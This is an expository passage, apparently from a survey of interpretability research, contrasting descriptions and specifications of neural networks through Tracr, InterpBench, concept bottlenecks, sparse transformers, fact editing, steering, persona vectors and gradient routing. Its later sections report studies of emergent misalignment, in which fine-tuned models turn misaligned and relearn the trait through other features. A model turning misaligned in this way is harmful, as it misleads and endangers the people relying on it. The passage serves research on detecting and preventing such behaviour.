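Suppose a prison authority now adopts the account with two variables as a specification for its next tool. The account could leave out the other 135 variables when it was only a description, provided they rarely changed the score, but the omission makes it ambiguous as a specification. It might mean that the new tool can use any other variable as long as the scores mostly agree, in which case a tool that uses ethnic background in a few cases would pass. Or it might mean that the tool can use no other variables, in which case it could not take good behaviour in prison into account. The authority has to decide which of these it intends, which the researchers who wrote the description did not have to do.

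An idealization causes a different problem from an omission because it is false, not just incomplete. A physicist who treats a slope as frictionless gets slightly inaccurate predictions, but an engineer who specifies a frictionless slope in a building plan is asking for something impossible. Even if a network can meet a requirement based on an idealization, it may learn to reproduce the false assumption, as the blood glucose network did when its simulator lacked feedback loops.

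A researcher who uses a replacement model to describe a language model can record each error and continue to study the rest of the network. If a developer instead required the language model to match the replacement, the language model would have to change its top choice in about half of cases. Nobody designed the replacement to give better answers than the original, so there is no reason to expect these changes to be improvements.

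Non-identifiability also matters more once an account becomes a requirement. Consider an alarm that should sound if exactly one of two sensors detects smoke, since this may mean that the other is broken. The task is XOR, and there are at least two ways to do it:

1. Check whether at least one sensor is on and whether both are on. Sound the alarm if the first check is true and the second is false.
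2. Check whether only the left sensor is on and whether only the right one is. Sound the alarm if either check is true.

Both designs give the right answer for every combination of sensors, so a researcher who only wants to predict when the alarm will sound can use either account. Méloux and colleagues found perfect alignments for two different XOR algorithms in the same network.

The two designs behave differently if a part fails. Suppose the check for "both are on" gets stuck at false. The first design will then give a false alarm whenever both sensors detect smoke. In the second design, a check stuck at false can silence the alarm but can never set it off. An engineer mainly worried about false alarms therefore has a reason to require the second design, and would have to reject a device that used the first even if it had never given a wrong answer.

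## Networks built to follow a stated design

Developers of neural networks usually have no design to build from, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it, networks are grown rather than built. But researchers have made some networks to a design. Some of these designs set every weight, while others only limit how many connections a network may have. Each design is a specification from the start, whether or not it also describes the resulting network.

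### Compiling a program into weights

The strictest method skips training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations on each token separately become MLPs, and operations that gather information from other tokens become attention heads.

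One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

1. Mark each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it is not.
2. At each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Output the average mark over the selected positions.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler works out which values each step can produce, builds an MLP for step 1 and an attention head for steps 2 and 3, and puts them in order. It also gives each variable its own entries in each token's list of activations. In this network the list has 14 entries, of which twelve represent the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. At the third token, the attention head divides its attention equally among the first three tokens, averages their marks (1, 0 and 0) and writes 1/3 into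 the last entry.

The program describes this network because the compiler derived the network's weights from the program. If the network gave 1/2 at the third token, Lindner and colleagues would look for a bug in the compiler rather than change the program. The network matches the program very closely but not perfectly, because some of the compiler's building blocks only approximate the program's operations.

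Reserving entries for every variable wastes space, so Lindner and colleagues also tried compressing the compiled networks. They trained a single matrix that maps the activations to fewer entries and kept all the other weights fixed. The training penalised wrong outputs and any departure from the original activations at each layer. The network that counts "x" shrank from 14 entries to 6 with no loss of performance.

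Compression preserved the network for a sorting program less faithfully. The program finds each number's place by counting how many of the others are smaller, so for the list 30, 10, 20 the counts are 2, 0 and 1. The compiled network has one entry for each possible place and switches on exactly one of them. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the places, which the compressed network seems to store as the size of a single number. The compiler's notes on what each entry means are therefore no longer true, even though the training penalised this kind of change. The program itself arguably still describes the network, since it does not specify how to store a place.

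Compiled networks are easier to interpret than trained ones because each variable has its own entries. They are also less capable in principle, since RASP cannot express the probabilities that a language model computes. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled networks as a "minimum bar" for an interpretability method. However, a method that fails on compiled networks might still work on trained ones, because it might rely on something that compiled networks lack.

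### Answer keys for circuit discovery

Researchers who find a circuit in an ordinary network cannot check it against the true circuit, because nobody knows what that is. *InterpBench*, by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, makes this check possible with 86 small transformers, each trained to contain a known circuit. In 85 of them the circuit comes from a program compiled with Tracr, and in the other it is a simplified version of the name-completion circuit.

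Gupta and colleagues used the strict form of interchange intervention training, which penalises the network if swapping activations outside the planned circuit changes its answer. When they left this penalty out, parts outside the circuit influenced the output. With the penalty, they could train the networks until every swap in a validation set had the required result. In a task where they compared weights, the distribution in their network was very similar to that in an ordinarily trained network, whereas most of the weights in a compiled network are zero.

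Gupta and colleagues score a method for discovering circuits by comparing the connections it reports with those in the design. They tested five methods on 16 of the networks. One method, ACDC, intervenes on connections to find which ones matter. It did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the network's parts (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on a few tasks showed no clear difference between the two.

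The benchmark judges descriptions against a specification, so a method loses marks for any connection that is not in the design. This is fair only if the network follows the design. Gupta and colleagues found some reason to doubt that it does, because zero ablation of parts outside the circuit changed the outputs, although mean ablation did not. The strict penalty allows such parts to make a constant contribution to every output, and zero ablation removes that contribution. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, though many researchers also distrust zero ablation. A discovery method that relied on zeroing could lose marks for detecting a real influence.

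The networks also had very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them to perfect scores. The small gradients may be why some gradient-based methods did badly, although one did about as well as ACDC. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the right circuit in these small networks will not give faithful results in large ones. That does not follow for gradient-based methods, which might fail here because of how the networks were made.

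Good scores are even harder to extrapolate to language models, because each network runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model has to do many things with the same weights. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, because the networks have too few features for the results to be very informative.

### Concept bottleneck models

A design can also fix just one stage of a network and leave the rest to training. A concept bottleneck model has to predict a list of named concepts first and then work out its answer from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) used this design to identify birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays. Following *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), we can write such a model as two functions:

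ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, ĉ is the list of predicted concept values and ŷ is the answer. The second function receives only ĉ, so the image can affect the answer only through the concept values. In the 2020 experiments, the models predicted the concepts accurately and were competitive with ordinary networks on the task itself.

The design does not guarantee that a value labeled "red wings" carries information about red wings and nothing else. Developers encourage this by adding a penalty for wrong concept predictions to the loss, with a weight they choose. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses a weight of 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds, and cautions that its results depend heavily on this choice.

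A network could predict concepts accurately without following its design, which is to identify the concepts first and infer the species from them. In the bird data, every training photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a network could instead recognise the species first and then report the attributes that go with it. It would score as well on the concepts as a network that detected each attribute in the photograph.

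### Information that leaks through the concepts

Concept models often pass on a number between 0 and 1 for each concept instead of a plain yes or no. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes an extreme case of how this can go wrong. The task is to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the two concepts are "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". None of the images show a 4 or a 5, so the true value of both concepts is always "no", and a classifier given the true values could only guess.

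But *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), which analyses the same example, reports that models can still reach high accuracy using the uninformative concepts. It explains that the concept values are a projection of the image and preserve some of its structure. For instance, a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it might receive 0.08 for "this is a 4" where a 0 receives 0.01. The second function can learn to use such differences to tell the digits apart.

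Researchers call this leakage. The network in the example has the form its design specifies, since everything that reaches the second function passes through two values with the right labels. But the design is false as a description, because the network does not decide whether a digit is odd by checking whether it is a 4 or a 5.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task by the condition

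I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, Y is the correct answer, Cᵢ is the true value of a concept and Ĉᵢ is the value the network predicts. For the digits, the right-hand side is zero because the true values never vary.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the average difference between the two sides for four kinds of concept model, with one training run each. The standard model scored 0.052, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number, scored 0.098. A third kind scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore does not by itself show that a network follows its design.

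Leakage makes it harder to use the concepts to understand or correct a network. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that users of a leaky model cannot read a concept value as the probability that the concept is present. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that correcting a concept value can also reduce a leaky model's accuracy. If a bird expert changes the value for "red wings" from 0.7 to 1, the answer should become more reliable, but the new value contains only the intended information and overwrites whatever else the network had stored there.

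One remedy is to round every concept value to yes or no, which would defeat the trick with the digits. *Promises and Pitfalls* warns that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the values take. For example, a pattern of wrong answers across 112 bird attributes could encode the species.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) helps explain why leakage is easy to miss. It calls a representation sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it keeps only that information. Concept accuracy is evidence that a representation is sufficient, but not that it is minimal.

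Leakage may be a problem with the chosen concepts rather than the network. *Promises and Pitfalls* suggests that if unrounded values predict the answer much better than rounded ones, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task and the developer should look for better ones. This is sensible advice for the digits, because retraining could not make "this is a 4" a good basis for telling odd from even when there are no 4s.

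### Limiting the number of connections

A developer can specify what a network's wiring should look like without choosing its concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which most of the weights had to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept as training went on. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

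The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with all activations outside the circuit fixed at their averages. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models (ones without the limit) that predicted code equally well.

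The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes, each a single neuron or channel, and 9 connections. An early MLP computes two values for each token. One is high for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that second value determines which mark the model predicts.

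Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

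The bracket circuit shows the difference between specifying a model's form and specifying its algorithm. Gao and colleagues specified only that the model should have few connections, and a model that averages the brackets meets this requirement. A developer who had specified an algorithm would probably have chosen counting, and would have to reject a model that averages. Gao and colleagues' account of the circuit is a description, which they had to discover after training and could have got wrong.

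Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, in which connections are limited, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser improves interpretability but reduces capability. Larger models do better on both, but Gao and colleagues could not preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as an open problem. Interpreting three circuits by hand also took about a day's work each, although the team had chosen them for their apparent simplicity.

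Later work has examined sparse models in more detail. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that, unlike in dense models, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies models with about 416 million parameters, trained at five levels of sparsity up to 90 per cent zeros, and treats sparsity as one factor that can change what researchers conclude about a circuit.

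Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Their model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but only 8 can be active for any one token. To measure how interpretable the neurons are, they had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. The predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing.

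This model can also be used to test interpretability methods, because each layer's output is the sum of at most 8 known vectors. Korznikov and colleagues measured how well two methods recover those vectors. A sparse autoencoder reached an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with the true vectors, and a transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The design determines the true vectors but not their meanings, so the neurons' labels are still descriptions, and some of them may be wrong.

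### Finding the circuit in a sparse network

A zero weight guarantees that one unit has no direct influence on another. Researchers still have to work out which of the remaining connections a task uses, and Drori (2026) argues in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that this search can go wrong. He trained his own sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than dense ones. He then gave the search a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, although no such circuit should have existed. A sensible task with pronouns needed about 10 nodes.

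Drori also tested sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", to match the first name. He searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. Many of the circuits he found followed this rule and were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender. The full model was still right 81 per cent of the time on those same-gender sentences, so it could not have been relying on that rule.

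Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training. He also set the nodes outside the circuit to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. He thinks averages might have given more faithful, though much larger, circuits. His results therefore do not refute the circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted, which they also tested in other ways.

### From sparse networks to ordinary ones

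In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train new models a downside that he and his colleagues accept because it makes the circuits so clean. Training sparse models in place of dense ones was not the main aim of this work, and they would also like to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones.

In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match a dense model that was already trained and stayed fixed, so the sparse model is a description of the dense one. They also trained maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker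 effect.

Making an existing model sparse by further training can change how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared which attention heads mattered in GPT-2 before and after such training, on name completion and one other task. The two sets overlapped only in part because the training had moved some of the computation to new pathways. A developer who deploys the sparse version can study it directly, but would have to test any circuit found there on the original GPT-2 before claiming that GPT-2 works the same way.

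## Using features to change behaviour

Most developers work with an already trained network and want to change something about it, such as a false answer or a hostile tone. Experiments have cast doubt on two seemingly obvious assumptions, that an accurate description of the network would help them and that a description must be accurate if people can use it to change the network's behaviour.

### Woodward on explanation and intervention

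In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that explaining an outcome means saying how it would have differed if something else had been different. The change must come from an intervention, which alters the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because pushing the needle down does not bring rain. Air pressure helps to explain the storm, because a change in the pressure would change the weather.

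Woodward's view links explanation to control, because anyone who can explain an outcome knows what would change it. But Woodward requires a relationship to hold only over some range of interventions. A spring, for example, stretches in proportion to the weight on it only until the weight is too great. Similarly, raising a feature's activation a little might change a chatbot's tone, but raising it a lot might produce gibberish.

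The reverse inference, from control to explanation, is weaker. An intervention on a network can produce a behaviour by a route that the network does not normally use, so its success may not show how the network usually produces that behaviour.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether knowing where a language model stores a fact helps to change it. They located facts with a method called causal tracing:

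1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "The Space Needle". In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activations for one token in a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

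If most of it returns, the restored activations carried the information. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts through the MLP layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then edited each fact with ROME, which alters the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. With p for the probability of the false answer, they scored each edit as

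(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

so that 1 means complete success.

Edits were generally no more successful in the layers where tracing had found the fact, although one would expect them to be. The correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13 in layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

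ROME scored above 96 per cent on average in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But this cannot fully explain why tracing predicted editing success so poorly, because they got similar results with other editing methods and when they tried to erase facts instead of replacing them. Tracing never accounted for more than a further 3.2 per cent of the variance. It helped most clearly in an artificial task that resembled tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the prompt.

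Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong about where the information is. A description of where GPT-J stores a fact may therefore be accurate but useless for choosing which layer to edit.

This is compatible with Woodward's view, because tracing and editing are different interventions. Tracing restores activations during one noisy run, whereas editing changes weights that the model uses on every run. A description based on tracing supports predictions about tracing, but whether it also supports predictions about editing needs a separate test.

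The result also weakens a common way of confirming descriptions. Many earlier studies identified a component as responsible for a behaviour, altered it, and treated the resulting change in behaviour as confirmation. If altering other components would have changed the behaviour just as well, the change is only weak evidence that the identified component was responsible.

In this kind of editing, the developer chooses a new answer and changes the weights until the model gives it. The new answer is a specification, but the claim about where the model stored the old fact is still a description.

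### Steering and detection in AxBench

Steering, unlike editing, does not change the model's weights. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions.

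Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. For example, an answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but a fluent and relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores nothing.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The detection score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

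| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting tells the model to include the concept. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights on example answers. The difference in means is the direction from the average activation on texts without the concept to the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

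The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but the worst in the table at steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose better autoencoder features, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. A direction can therefore reliably indicate a concept even if adding it has little useful effect on what the model writes.

Wu and colleagues caution that the automatic process that produced the labels tends to focus on individual words and miss more abstract concepts. The labels may therefore explain some of the autoencoders' poor results.

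### When the right label fails and the wrong one works

People usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that mainly respond to the input from features that mainly affect the output. One Gemma feature in the paper activates strongly on the word "primary", so "primary" is a correct label. But raising this feature moderately did not make the model write about anything primary, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school". The model behaved as if it had just read "primary" and had to supply the next word. Similarly, raising a feature associated with "contact" produced text full of "lenses".

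Another feature made the model write fluently about hair, although none of the words that activated it most strongly referred to hair. A label based on those words would have misdescribed the feature's effect on the output, but steering with the feature still worked. In Gemma, features that respond to the input are most common in early layers, and features that affect the output are most common in late ones. A late feature might be active on "she brushed her" because "hair" is likely to come next.

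To find features that steer well, Arad and colleagues increase each feature's activation while the model reads a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and measure how likely the words associated with that feature become. On AxBench, discarding features that did poorly on this test raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

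Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement over the original AxBench results of 0.191 and 0.140. However, most of the improvement in layer 31 was present before they discarded any features. They suggest that this is because their sample of instructions was different or because the judging model's scores are unstable. The higher averages also cover only the features that passed the test, so they don't help a developer who needs a feature that failed. Prompting scored about 1.07 in both layers.

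Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels instead. They matched features to the tags that users of Stack Exchange forums put on their posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. The comparison is not exact, because they chose a separate steering strength for each feature and used simpler labels, which also raised the scores for prompting. They also found that the judging model sometimes gave a text no points for the concept even though the text was clearly about it.

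Jørgensen and Hansen found that their features steered nearly as well without the test that Arad and colleagues had proposed. This is surprising if a feature's effect on the output is hard to predict from the inputs that activate it. One possible reason is that Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the topics of whole posts. A post about baseball usually stays on baseball, so a feature that detects the topic may also help to predict the next words. A feature that detects the word "primary" is less likely to help in this way, because the next word is rarely "primary" again.

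Interpretability predicts steering to some extent. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders. A language model described each autoencoder's features, then used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate those features. The researchers ranked the autoencoders by how accurate these predictions were, and again by how well the autoencoders steered. The rank correlation was 0.298, which means that in about 65 per cent of pairs, the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better.

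They then selected the features in each autoencoder that most affected the model's predictions. The correlation between interpretability and the percentage improvement from this selection was −0.069, with a margin of error that includes zero. They conclude that interpretability and usefulness diverge among the best features for steering. But the figure measures improvement, and an autoencoder that steered badly at first has more room to improve, so it does not show that less interpretable autoencoders steer as well as more interpretable ones after selection. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports the narrower point that selection matters. It finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it.

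Steering can also fail because of the rest of the model's training. *PERSONA* (2026) found that vectors for traits that conflict with safety training, such as being self-interested, had limited effect even at high strengths. A researcher who judged such a vector's label only by the steering result could therefore reject a correct label.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering is good evidence for a label because it is a causal experiment, not just a correlation in one dataset. This holds for labels that describe a feature's effects. If raising a feature makes the model write about baseball, that is strong evidence that the feature can have this effect, but weak evidence about when the feature is normally active. Jørgensen and Hansen also call steering "controlled damage", and a damaged model may be a poor guide to how the intact one works.

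A developer who steers a model holds the desired behaviour fixed and adjusts the activations to produce it. If the steering fails, the developer can try another strength, feature or label, so the label is still a description.

### Adding a trait during training

Features can also affect what a model learns during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning can teach a model more than its developers intended. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task also starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

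Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues developed in 2025, aims to prevent such changes. It relies on a persona vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes how to make one for a trait such as "evil":

1. Instruct a language model to answer questions in an evil character, and keep the answers that a second model judges to be evil.
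2. Collect answers that are not evil in the same way.
3. Run the model that will be fine-tuned on both sets, average its activations over each set of answers, and subtract the second average from the first.

The result is a vector v for each layer. During fine-tuning, developers add it to the activations h in one layer, with a strength α:

h ← h + αv

After fine-tuning, they stop adding it.

Developers can add an "evil" vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning to stop the model from becoming evil. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with the vector added, the model doesn't have to move in that direction to fit the data. Suppose the activations have a strength of 2 along the evil direction, and the model would fit the training data best with a strength of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 3. If developers add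 3 themselves, the strength is already 5, so training leaves the weights' contribution at 2. When they stop adding the vector, the strength returns to 2.

By the same arithmetic, subtracting the vector during training should backfire. If developers subtract 3, the strength falls to −1, and training has to add 6 to reach 5. When they stop subtracting, the strength is 8. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that is consistent with this. Steering a model away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24 to about 51 per cent, whereas steering it in a random direction lowered the rate. This is only one result, but it is good evidence that the effect depends on the direction of steering and not just on disturbing the model.

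Developers have to find a suitable strength by experiment, because the gap in a real model is not known in advance. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tried strengths of 1 and 5 and found that 5 worked better. A persona vector may also affect more than the trait it is named after. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) therefore varies the strength from 0 to 3 and measures both how strongly the resulting models express the trait and how readily they comply with harmful requests.

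Developers calculate the persona vector before fine-tuning and hold it fixed while the weights change. The vector starts as a description of the original model, because it is supposed to show where that model represents the trait. The requirement that fine-tuning not strengthen the trait is a specification. If training changes how the model represents the trait, the fixed vector will no longer describe the model accurately, even if developers still use it to enforce the requirement.

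### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept from the activations during training instead of adding it. For a single direction u of length 1, the operation is

h ← h − (h · u)u

Ablating u during training sets the strength along it to zero, whatever the weights are. In the example above, training cannot improve the fit by raising the strength from 2 to 5, because the ablation would remove the increase. The training signal through that direction disappears. If the strength is still 2 when the ablation ends, the model has not learned the trait along u.

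Drake and Eberstadt also tested this kind of ablation in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing a persona direction on every run during fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned answers without ablation | With the persona direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank (few trainable weights) | 4.75% | 1.6% |
| Full, model with 32 billion parameters | 21.4% | 9.8% |

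Ablating a random direction in the low-rank case left the rate at 4.4 per cent, so the reduction depended on the choice of direction. The model still learned the intended narrow coding skill. These results are better evidence for the description of the persona direction than steering alone would be, because they show that the model used the direction when it learned to be misaligned. But nearly half of the misalignment remained after full fine-tuning, so the description was incomplete.

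Where the training data reward an unwanted trait, a model under ablation still fits them badly, because ablation, unlike preventative steering, does not supply the trait. Training can then reduce the loss by producing the trait in another way. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) found signs of this with a related method, which discourages a model from strengthening a fixed set of features during fine-tuning. Across six kinds of training data, the method reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95 per cent without making the model worse at its task. With prolonged fine-tuning, however, misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers.

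Both methods hold the chosen directions fixed and make the weights adapt to the restriction. Developers may intend to specify that the model should not learn to be misaligned, but they enforce only that it should not learn this through particular features, so it can still learn to be misaligned through other features.

### Choosing where a network learns

The methods so far depend on finding the right feature in a trained model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, avoid this search by deciding in advance where a network will store something. They note that a model can quickly relearn a concept that researchers have pruned from it, and suggest that this may be because it is hard to identify exactly the right part of a trained network.

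As training passes gradients backwards through the network, gradient routing multiplies them by numbers that depend on the training example. For a unit v that feeds into units u,

gradient at v = Σ_u α(v,u) × (gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

Ordinary training sets every α to 1. Setting an α to 0 stops the example from changing the weights through that connection. The network still uses the connection to compute its output, so routing affects only what it learns.

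Cloud and colleagues first tested this on an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into a list of 32 numbers and then reconstructs the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the list and 5 to 9 to the second half. To check the split, they trained separate decoders that could each read only one half. The decoder for the second half reconstructed 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. By contrast, an ordinary autoencoder trained on only one set of digits can usually reconstruct the other set quite well too.

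Researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", they blocked the gradients to all but one entry in the list of activations in layers 6 to 18. After training, they could make the model write about California by adding one number to that entry. The entry was also associated with words for which they had not blocked any gradients, including "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas".

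Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It presumably happens because, once an entry helps to predict one word about the American West, training also uses it for others. Absorption is useful when developers can label only some of the relevant data, because what the network learns from unlabelled examples may end up in the same place. But developers also have to find out what else the entry contains, because they specified only that learning about "California" should go there and did not exclude learning about Oregon.

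Absorption matters most for removing knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. They added extra neurons to some layers, routed selected words from these stories to the new neurons during training, and then deleted the neurons. They then trained the model briefly on the other stories, which repaired some of the damage. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this method worked better than every alternative they tested, including training a new model without the labelled stories. That new model still learns from the unlabelled forest stories, but routing can capture some of what the model learns from them in the neurons that are later deleted.

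They also trained an agent that moves around a grid to reach two kinds of square, "diamond" and "ghost", and routed the two behaviours to different modules. They could then steer the agent towards diamonds by switching off the ghost module, even when they had labels for only 1 per cent of the training data.

Before training with gradient routing, developers choose where the network should store a piece of knowledge, and training then adjusts the weights to match. The statement "this entry is for California" is therefore a specification from the start. Cloud and colleagues needed the separate decoders to check whether the trained network really held the knowledge in that entry and only there.

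### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to choose what a model learns from each training example. It calls this intentional design. Thomas McGrath sets out the idea in Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the approach. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, it published the essay alongside news of a $150 million fundraise.

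McGrath's example is a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would make the model better at maths, but it would also teach the model to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two, Goodfire uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. For a text with T tokens, the score of a feature f is

s_f = (1/T) Σ_t z_f,t (g_t · d_f)

Here z_f,t is the activation of the feature at token t, d_f is its direction and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activations. The score estimates how much training on the text would affect that feature. Because each feature has a label, the scores turn a weight update into a readable list. In the example, the list includes pirate speech and less obvious items, such as encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So".

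A developer could then keep the maths and discard the pirate speech. McGrath also imagines a language model that makes these choices for every example, guided by a written set of principles. He acknowledges other ways to handle the pirate speech, such as generating maths solutions without it, but says intentional design would not need additional data.

Projecting out pirate speech, the obvious way to discard it, means removing the part of the gradient that points along the pirate directions. Goodfire claims that this fails because the model learns another way to express the concept. Suppose the strength of the pirate speech is a + b, where a comes from the known feature and b from some other part of the model. At first, a is 2 and b is 0, and a total of 5 fits the training data best. If developers block changes to a, training can raise b to 3, and the model talks like a pirate as much as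 it would have without the projection.

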